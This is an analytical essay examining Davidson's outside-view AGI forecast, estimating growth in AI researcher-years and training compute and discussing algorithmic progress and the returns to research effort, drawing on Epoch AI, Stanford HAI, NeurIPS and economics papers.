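The forecasts in the central column use different start dates. The calendar-year and researcher-year counts begin in 1956, but two of the four compute methods begin at 10²¹ FLOP, so half the weight in the compute figure is on a late start. Davidson does this deliberately, because he finds the two-week argument plausible if compute drives progress and sees less reason for a late start with the other units. If all three counts begin in 1956, the central forecasts are about 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 10% to 12% for compute, where the range covers the exchange-rate method and the lifetime anchor. Most of the gap between researcher-years and compute then disappears.

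The central forecasts differ by a factor of nearly four depending on the unit, although Epoch AI writes that the probabilities vary only "a little". That description fits the low column, where a sceptic gets about 2% with any unit. The first-trial probability still matters more than the unit, since raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the calendar-year forecast by six.

### Changing the size of a trial and changing the unit

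Some of the arbitrary choices in a forecast of this kind do no harm. Using months instead of years left the calendar-year forecast at 4.2% once the first-trial probability was reduced to match. Davidson reports that such forecasts agree to two significant figures if there are more than five past trials and more than five future ones. The compute calculation above used factors of ten where he used increases of 1% or less, and gave nearly the same answers.

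He calls a change of unit trivial if it leaves the ratio between the numbers of trials in any two periods unchanged, as switching from years to months does. Switching from years to researcher-years is not a trivial change, because it puts far more trials in 2020 than in 1960.

By this test, however, switching from calendar years to 1% increases in research is also trivial if research grows at a steady rate. With either unit, 2021 to 2036 has a quarter as many trials as 1957 to 2020. The forecast still doubles, because Davidson converts the first-trial probability using the growth of a typical field instead of the growth of AI. If he had kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of AI research at 25%, its value with calendar years, β would have risen from 299 to about 741 typical years and the forecast would have stayed at 4.2%.

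The doubling is therefore justified only if 1/300 doesn't already allow for AI's fast growth. Davidson says he tried to exclude that growth, and if he succeeded, the higher forecast follows. A forecaster who chose 1/300 with other fast-growing fields in mind would count the growth twice by switching to researcher-years, and should stay close to 4%.

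## How many researchers have worked on AI, and how fast is the number growing?

Counting effort in researcher-years requires knowing how many people worked on AI in each year since 1956, and nobody has collected those figures. The available data start decades later and count papers, conference attendees or job adverts. Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers, and compared several indirect measures instead.

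| Stand-in | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers | 20 years to 2019 | 11.4% |
| All AI publications, as counted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | 1980 to 2019 | 9% |
| The same OECD count | last ten years of that period | 3% |
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences | 2011 to 2018 | 21% |
| 22,400 published researchers in 2019, if there were 10 in 1956 | 1956 to 2019 | 13% |
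| 200,000 researchers in the technology industry in 2017, if there were 10 in 1956 | 1956 to 2017 | 17% |

Davidson also cites an unpublished article by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the growth between 3% and 12%. Davidson preferred the figure based on peer-reviewed papers, which comes from the 2019 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI.

The rates are furthest apart for the 2010s, when the OECD's count grew by 3% a year and conference attendance by 21%. A count of all publications includes older branches of AI that were probably shrinking. The largest conferences concentrate on machine learning, which was booming, and also attract students, recruiters and curious people from neighbouring fields. The number of people doing AI research probably grew at a rate somewhere between the two.

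### Why headcounts differ tenfold

The two headcounts in the table differ by a factor of nine because they cover different people. The 22,400 are authors who published at leading conferences in one year. The 200,000 come from a study by the Chinese technology company Tencent, and they include many people who build AI products and never publish.

Newer counts differ even more. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI in March 2026. It counts anyone who helps to design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, including project managers. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million when applied to the same data.

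To get the narrower figure, they trained a classifier to recognise adverts for AI development jobs, then multiplied the share of each occupation's adverts it picked out by the number of people employed in that occupation. This assumes that an occupation's adverts resemble its existing jobs, which nobody has tested directly for AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the source Davidson relied on, counts people who have produced visible AI work, such as research papers, data sets or new models. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "researcher". The United States had 220,520 of them in 2025, less than half of CSET's figure. The 21 countries listed had about 523,000 in total, excluding China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

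Davidson's forecast depends much more on how fast a count grows than on its size. If authors at leading conferences always make up a tenth of the AI workforce, both groups grow at the same rate and contribute the same number of 1% increases. But a count overstates growth if its definition widens over time. The 17% figure compares a handful of scientists in 1956 with everyone Tencent could find in the technology industry in 2017, so part of that growth comes from the wider definition. The 13% figure is a fairer comparison because the people at Dartmouth were much more like today's conference authors than like today's product engineers.

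The estimated growth rate still depends on Davidson's guess that there were ten researchers in 1956. If there were thirty, the same 22,400 authors would imply growth of 11% a year, and if there were a hundred, 9%.

### The series since 2019

AI publications have kept growing, though not especially fast. Stanford HAI counts English-language computer science publications that a classifier identifies as AI. Its count rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year, but grew only 6.3% in 2024.

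NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, provides a longer series. Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics* lists 90 accepted papers in 1987, the conference's first year, and 140 in 1994. The conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) gives 5,290 for 2025. Growth over the 38 years averaged 11.3% a year, almost exactly Davidson's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since NeurIPS is an unusually successful conference and its organisers decide how many papers to accept.

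Submissions avoid that problem, and they have grown faster. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), they rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or 18% a year. But adding up submissions across conferences would count some papers twice, because authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere. The forum user root (2025) reports in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* that ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, received 19,797 submissions. Some of these were probably among the roughly 16,000 papers that NeurIPS had just rejected.

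A change in a conference's format can distort its attendance figures, as it did at NeurIPS. The fact sheet lists 1,676 people in 2012, 13,000 in 2019 and about 26,400 in 2025. Attendance grew by an average of 34% a year until 2019 and 12.5% a year since, or 24% a year over the whole period. It jumped to 22,823 when the conference went online in 2020 and fell to 15,390 by 2022, although AI research did not shrink by a third in those two years. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about its total for the major AI conferences, which reached 101,120 in 2025, because organisers find it hard to measure online attendance.

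The fact sheet also lists 21,921 technical reviewers for NeurIPS 2025, nearly as many people as the 22,400 authors in the 2019 count. Most of these reviewers are presumably active researchers, so the number of people publishing across the leading conferences must now be well above the 2019 figure.

Job adverts suggest faster growth than papers do. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita find about 1.6 million adverts for AI development jobs in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026, with 331,445 of them in 2025. At a steady rate, the yearly number would have had to grow about 25% a year for a fifth of the adverts to appear in 2025. But the number of adverts varies with the economy, and it fell in 2023. Many adverts are also for data engineers and software developers who apply existing techniques.

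### Staff at the leading companies

Companies at the frontier have grown faster than any of these series. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives these estimates:

| Company | Employees in 2025 | Staff multiply each year by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4 |

The numbers come mostly from market research firms, which don't publish their methods. Counts from Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, a database built on company statements and press reports, would give a yearly growth factor of 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Headcounts are clearly growing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing.

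These are counts of employees, and a growing share of new hires do not do research. Epoch AI's *AI Lab Job Postings* finds that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because Epoch AI counts only the main AI division at Google but the whole of OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside that division.

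Even if only a few companies could build AGI, their growth rates can overstate how fast the total research effort is growing, because a company can double its staff by hiring people who already work on AI, which adds no researcher-years. The rates also can't last. If the trends in the LessWrong post continued to 2047, Anthropic would have 600 billion employees, a figure the post calls ridiculous.

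Paper counts miss much of the work done by company staff. In Stanford HAI's data, industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025 but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. The number of industry papers among the hundred most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. A forecaster who relies on papers therefore sees least of the research closest to the largest AI systems, and may see less of it each year.

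### From a yearly headcount to a running total

All these series measure how much research happens in a year, while each of Davidson's trials is a 1% increase in the total research done so far. Suppose a field that has always grown by 11% a year has 1,000 researchers now. It had 901 last year, 812 the year before, and so on back, which adds up to about 10,100 researcher-years. About half of them, 5,200, came from the last seven years. If the field had always grown by 20% a year, half would have come from the last four.

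At 11% growth, research done before 1980 therefore makes up less than 1% of the researcher-years up to 2026. The missing early data still matter, because the number of trials, counted as 1% increases since 1956, depends on the ratio between the total now and the total then. Doubling the estimate for 1956 removes 70 trials, as many as halving the estimate for today. At 11% growth, it takes more than six years to add that many.

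If the field in the example began to grow by 25% a year, its total stock of past research would grow by only 12% in the first year and 18% in the fifth. In the 2010s, too, the workforce probably grew much faster than the stock of past research. A forecaster who puts the latest growth in conference attendance directly into Davidson's formula will count too many trials.

### Counting better researchers as more researchers

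A thousand researchers in 2026 may do more or less research than a thousand did in 2010. Davidson wanted to control for quality but had no data. The adjustment affects the growth rate only if average quality changes. If headcount grows by 20% a year while inexperienced newcomers lower average quality by 3% a year, quality-adjusted labour grows by about 16% a year. Average quality could instead be rising if AI has been drawing stronger people away from physics and mathematics.

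A standard way for economists to make this adjustment is to divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker and call the result the number of effective researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues do this, and they are the source of the 4.3% that Davidson uses for a typical field. If a field spends $10 billion a year and the skilled wage is $200,000, it has 50,000 effective researchers. If spending then doubles and the wage rises by half, the number grows by a third. Someone who earns twice the skilled wage counts as two researchers, on the assumption that pay reflects what people contribute.

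That assumption fits AI poorly. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses came to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. At $200,000 a year per person, the method counts this as about 31,500 effective workers, six times the number of people the company employed that September. Some of the difference may reflect exceptional ability, but much of it surely reflects companies bidding against each other for scarce staff. If the method is applied to whole research budgets, it also counts money spent on chips as researchers, which defeats the purpose of measuring labour and compute separately.

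Davidson's speed-up factor also mixes two measures, since it compares growth in AI papers, a count of output, with growth in effective researchers in the typical field, which is spending adjusted for wages. If AI were measured by wage-adjusted spending too, its growth since 2012 would almost certainly be faster than 11%, because spending on it has risen so steeply. This suggests that his central figure is somewhat low, but it isn't a reason to adopt the spending measure.

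Paper counts have a new problem because AI systems can now write papers. The NeurIPS 2026 track for papers that argue a position required humans to write most of the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers requested evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total (NeurIPS, 2026). The share of submissions raising this concern is probably lower elsewhere, because AI systems can produce an essay more easily than a paper with experiments.

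If AI tools let each researcher write 10% more papers each year than the year before, growth of 18% in submissions would correspond to growth of only 7% in researchers. An AI system that does research may deserve to count as labour itself, but a paper count can't separate its work from that of the person using it. Davidson's 11.4% figure predates these tools, and the slower growth in publications in 2024 suggests that their effect on paper counts was still small then.

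### A range for growth since 2012

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. Since then the number of AI researchers has plausibly grown by 10% to 20% a year, with 15% as a reasonable middle estimate. Publications grew by about 9% a year, which is probably too low because so much industrial research goes unpublished. Attendance at NeurIPS and American job adverts grew by roughly 25% a year, which is probably too high because both include many people who don't do research. If the workforce grew by 11% a year before 2012, the range implies that total researcher-years have since grown by 10% to 16% a year on average. Davidson's forecast changes by only a few percentage points across that range, so the uncertainty is tolerable.

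The best proxy for the number of people trying to build AGI would be the number of different people who publish at the main machine learning conferences each year. It counts each person once, however many papers they write with or without AI, and it leaves out visitors and sales staff. The only growth rate Davidson gives for such a count is 19%, between 2018 and 2019. Until someone extends the count to earlier and later years, the number of peer-reviewed papers remains the best long series. A forecaster should add a few percentage points to its growth rate for the years since 2012, because more of the work moved into companies that publish little of it.

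## How much compute has AI used, and how fast is it growing?

The history of AI compute is easier to reconstruct than the history of the AI workforce. Anyone who knows an old model's size and how much data it learned from can roughly estimate how much arithmetic its training took, even if nobody recorded the number. Epoch AI has collected such estimates in a database of more than 3,000 systems, the earliest from 1950.

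For AI's first half-century, compute grew mainly because computers got cheaper. On Davidson's figures, the price of a FLOP fell by about 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, so a dollar bought 49% more computation each year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, which is growth of 52% a year. The two rates are close, so researchers were evidently spending roughly constant sums. After 2010 the doubling time shortened to about six months, and from late 2015 companies also trained some very large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. For the largest language models since 2020, it estimates 5 times a year (90% confidence interval 4 to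 6).

The table below tracks the compute used by the largest single system, which is what Davidson counts, and treats each 1% increase as one trial. It starts where he does, with the compute one dollar bought in 1956.

| Date | Largest system on Epoch AI's lists | Training compute (FLOP) | Trials since the row above | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | None (one dollar's worth of compute) | 6 × 10⁵ | | |
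| September 2010 | A language model from Johns Hopkins University | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2,540 | 50 |
| September 2016 | Google's translation system | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1,180 | 200 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 390 | 110 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 420 | 150 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 320 | 140 |

Until 2010 there were just under 50 trials a year, and the falling price of compute would have produced 40 of them without any increase in spending. The record also rises in jumps. It went from 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016 to only 2.2 × 10²² three years later, an increase that adds about 120 trials. It then rose fivefold over the next six weeks, ending with the release of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

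An early measurement of this growth did not predict what followed. *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. At that rate, the largest run by May 2020 would have used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two hundred times what GPT-3 used. OpenAI's main comparison was a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Epoch AI's list now puts AlphaGo Zero at only about 1,400 times AlexNet. The gap probably comes from the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data, which can take far more compute than learning from them does.

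If OpenAI's figure is right, AlphaGo Zero held the record from 2017 until GPT-3, and most of the trials in the table's 2020 row fall in a single year. Davidson's formula uses only the total by 2020, which is the same either way.

### Estimating one training run

For a language model, the simplest method multiplies its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as much again, so

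compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other direct method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that has become a standard unit of AI computing, and it can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. At full speed, 246 million hours would come to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of a little under 60%. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts the variation in utilisation across large runs at less than a factor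 of two over six years. The weaker input is the number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI extrapolated from an earlier model, Grok 3, with the help of vague public statements by xAI.

When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It takes the median across tests. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates compute for developers with unusually good algorithms, because their models get high scores from little compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a great deal of extra computation when they answer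 a question.

An error of 2.2 times shifts the count by 79 trials, which is about half a year of recent growth but less than 2% of the roughly 4,800 trials since 1956. Mistakes about single models therefore have little effect on the long series, but they can badly distort comparisons between consecutive years.

Secrecy is harder to correct for, because the same companies withhold their figures every time. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

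In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his remarks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it graded as speculative. McCandlish's claim covers only most of the 2026 models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the post that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

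Nesov's reply also shows that the amount of useful work per FLOP depends on the number format. Chips usually calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Rubin chips calculate 4.4 times as fast. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore carry out several times as many operations without a matching gain in useful work, and it is not always clear which format a published estimate assumes.

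### The largest known run

Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so the record for the largest training run grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between them. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody has beaten it, the record has grown by a factor of only 3.1 a year since GPT-3, and Davidson's method counts no trials for the seventeen months since Grok 4's release in July 2025. AI systems kept improving quickly over those months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

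A company may have passed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without announcing it, but secrecy doesn't fully explain the pause. Epoch AI once projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below that threshold, so the projection looks too high unless other developers use much more compute.

One reason for holding back was disappointment with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was a very large model for its time, and many people thought it performed poorly for the compute it used. Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to the newsletter Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks the compute in a single training run is no longer a good measure of what a model can do, because algorithms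 have improved so fast, according to 机器之心. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Despite the pause, record training compute has grown faster than in one of the two scenarios behind Davidson's compute forecast. His cheaper scenario had a $100 million training run in 2036 using 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. Grok 4 had already reached 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 by mid-2025, at an estimated cost of $490 million.

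### More money, cheaper chips and longer runs

Compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Since compute grows fivefold a year, the FLOP each dollar buys must grow by about 43% a year, which is close to the 49% annual rise in AI chips' performance per dollar since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in compute.

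The 49% matches the average since 1956 on Davidson's figures, so hardware has not been getting cheaper unusually fast. The change after 2010 was that people were prepared to spend more. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

In a comparison of GPT-3 with Grok 4, spending accounts for a little under two-thirds of the growth in compute, rather than four-fifths. The cost of the largest training run rose about a hundredfold, from $4.6 million to $490 million, while a dollar bought about 15 times as much compute. The four-fifths figure is probably better, because both costs are estimates and this comparison uses only two models.

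Part of the extra spending goes to longer training runs. A company that rents the same chips for twice as long spends twice as much and gets twice the compute. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would mean runs get about 70% longer each year. This source of growth must run out before the others, since no company wants to wait several years for a model.

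### One run, one company or the whole world

Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that AI researchers use, but used the largest training run as a proxy. The two now differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company has the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100s. That capacity could supply 15 billion H100-hours in a year, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would use less than 2% of them.

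OpenAI uses some of the rest to answer its users' requests, so not all of it goes to research. The split is mostly secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Forecasters can't construct the series Davidson wanted until several companies publish such figures over several years.

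Spending gives a rough idea of how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each dollar also buys 49% more compute every year, compute grows about 6x a year at Anthropic and 4.5x at OpenAI. These rates include the chips that serve customers, so research compute could be growing more slowly.

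The best-documented total is the world stock of AI chips, which reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stanford HAI's chart implies almost fivefold growth a year from 0.05 million in early 2022, but it presumably leaves out older chips and so exaggerates the early growth. Sales of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so growth in the stock should slow too.

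At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, about 70% of all the computation that AI chips have ever done would fall within the past twelve months. By comparison, half of all researcher-years took about seven years to accumulate. The world's stock of AI chips is also a very loose measure of effort toward AGI. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, and many of the chips do routine work for other businesses.

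Counting FLOP may also understate the growth in how much work the chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run, GPT-3 to December 2026, if Grok 4 is still the record | 3.1× | 114 |
| World stock of AI chips since 2022 | 3.3× | 120 |
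| Largest run, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2× | 145 |
| OpenAI's compute, from its spending | 4.5× | 150 |
| Largest language models, trend since 2020 | 5× | 162 |
| Anthropic's compute, from its spending | 6× | 180 |

Over six years, the lowest rate gives about 680 trials and the highest about 1,080. The 400-trial difference is large for six years of growth, but it is only a tenth of the roughly 4,100 trials that Davidson counted before 2021. The measures differ far more over single years. Counting by the record gives no new trials since July 2025, while counting by the world stock gives about 170, if the stock kept growing at the same rate.

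### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

None of these measures includes improvements in how developers use their chips. Epoch AI defines software progress, which most people call algorithmic progress, as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. If reaching a given capability takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, algorithmic progress has been threefold a year.

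The usual estimate is also threefold. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. Its estimate is higher but still broadly consistent with earlier work.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much larger number, estimating that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and fits a line through the models that, when released, had reached a given level of capability with the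 least compute so far.

Much of this comes from a few large, inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for what they could do, so the next models to match them look extremely efficient. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's methods or outputs. Since nobody has reached AGI, the slower rate at the frontier is the relevant one for counting effort toward it.

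The threefold estimate may be biased as well. To separate the effects of algorithms and compute, an analyst compares models from the same year to see how much extra compute improves performance, then attributes the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. This works only if developers with more compute have algorithms no better or worse than everyone else's. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If developers with ten times the compute also have algorithms twice as good, the analyst attributes too much to compute and estimates algorithmic progress at only 1.6-fold a year. If their algorithms are half as good, the estimate is 9.6-fold. Either is possible, because rich companies can hire the best researchers, but companies short of chips have more reason to make their algorithms efficient.

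Another difficulty is that some algorithms help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat the older networks it replaced by a margin that grew with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. When a gain appears only because the run got bigger, there is no single right way to divide the credit between the algorithm and the added compute.

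Effective compute multiplies training compute by algorithmic progress, so it doesn't require dividing credit between them. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and adds 272 trials, compared with 162 for training compute alone. The selection bias would matter less here, because an analyst who credits too little to algorithms credits too much to compute. But that holds only if both estimates come from the same analysis. Forecasters usually multiply measured growth in training compute by a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, so any bias in that estimate carries over into the product.

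Effective compute has a more basic fault when used for an outside-view prior. It combines training compute, which is an input, with better algorithms, which are a result of research, and the person in isolation is not supposed to know how well that research went. Using researcher-years and effective compute as separate units also counts the same research twice, once as labour and once as its results.

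Davidson counts compute and research separately and converts between them with X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of research. He set X at 5 based on progress on ImageNet, where algorithms improved by about 1.7 times a year. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year and total researcher-years grow by 10% to 16% a year, the same reasoning gives an X between 7 and 12. Faster algorithmic progress therefore lowers a forecast based on compute, because each doubling of compute counts for less relative to a doubling of research.

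## How quickly do the returns to more researchers fall?

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of progress. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, because people take the easy ones first. People who work at the same time also get in each other's way, by chasing the same idea or repeating each other's experiments. The research equation needs a separate exponent for each effect:

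dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

This is the equation behind Davidson's 1% trials, with φ for the effect of past progress and an added exponent, λ, for crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and if λ is 0, the extra researchers add nothing.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). That rate stays constant when the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the drag from a rising A, which happens when

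growth of A = r × growth of L, with r = λ/(1−φ).

Economists measure the returns to research with r, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 2% a year, even though each improvement takes more people than the last. Calendar years therefore work as a rough unit of effort as long as the workforce grows at a steady rate, because each year brings the same percentage gain.

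### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). For each technology, they divided the growth rate of an output, such as computer chip density or crop yield, by the effective number of researchers working on it. They called the result research productivity, which would stay constant if φ were 1 and there were no crowding.

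"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by an average of about 5% a year. In drug discovery, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell about fivefold. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

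Returns to research effort can be high even while research productivity falls. The return, r, is the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the research workforce behind it grew by about 7%, so r for Moore's law is about 5. American economic productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.2%, so r is about 0.3. Researchers became less productive in both cases.

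The figure for the whole economy is also the easiest to dispute. An idea shows up in productivity statistics only once companies use it and customers pay for the result. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in *Asterisk* magazine, offers the alternative explanation that ideas have become harder to sell. If that is right, the returns to research itself are higher than 0.3.

### Do extra researchers speed up progress at all?

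Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 in their central estimate for the economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the equation to the same American data and let both exponents vary. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and could not reject a λ of 0 (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it almost impossible to estimate the two exponents separately. They calculated that the 67 years of data give about as much information on each exponent as three independent years would. Their estimate of the ratio r is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

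Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data alone don't particularly support the idea that more researchers drove American productivity growth. The data don't support the opposite view either, since a λ of 1 or even 2 fits about as well as 0.

Estimating the exponents separately requires a field where effort rose and fell irregularly. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is one of the few such cases with good records. Its developers log how many tests of proposed changes they run each day and how much stronger each version is. From 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08), which means that doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%. They reject a λ of 0 with p = 0.004. They also estimate that 1 − φ is 0.48 (standard error 0.07), which puts φ near 0.5 and well below 1.

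This evidence has two weaknesses. The measure of effort is the number of tests, which is closer to a measure of compute than of people. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly cause the effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none.

### Crowding in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021) studied crowding directly in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that in a very large field, overloaded readers would rely on well-known papers, and new ideas arriving at the same time would crowd each other out.

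The citation records fit that prediction. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

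Chu and Evans also classified papers as disruptive if later work tended to cite them without citing the earlier work those papers built on. The share of disruptive papers falls from 49% in a field of 1,000 papers a year to 13% in a field of 100,000. The share that rank among the most disruptive 5% falls from 8.8% to 0.6% over the same range.

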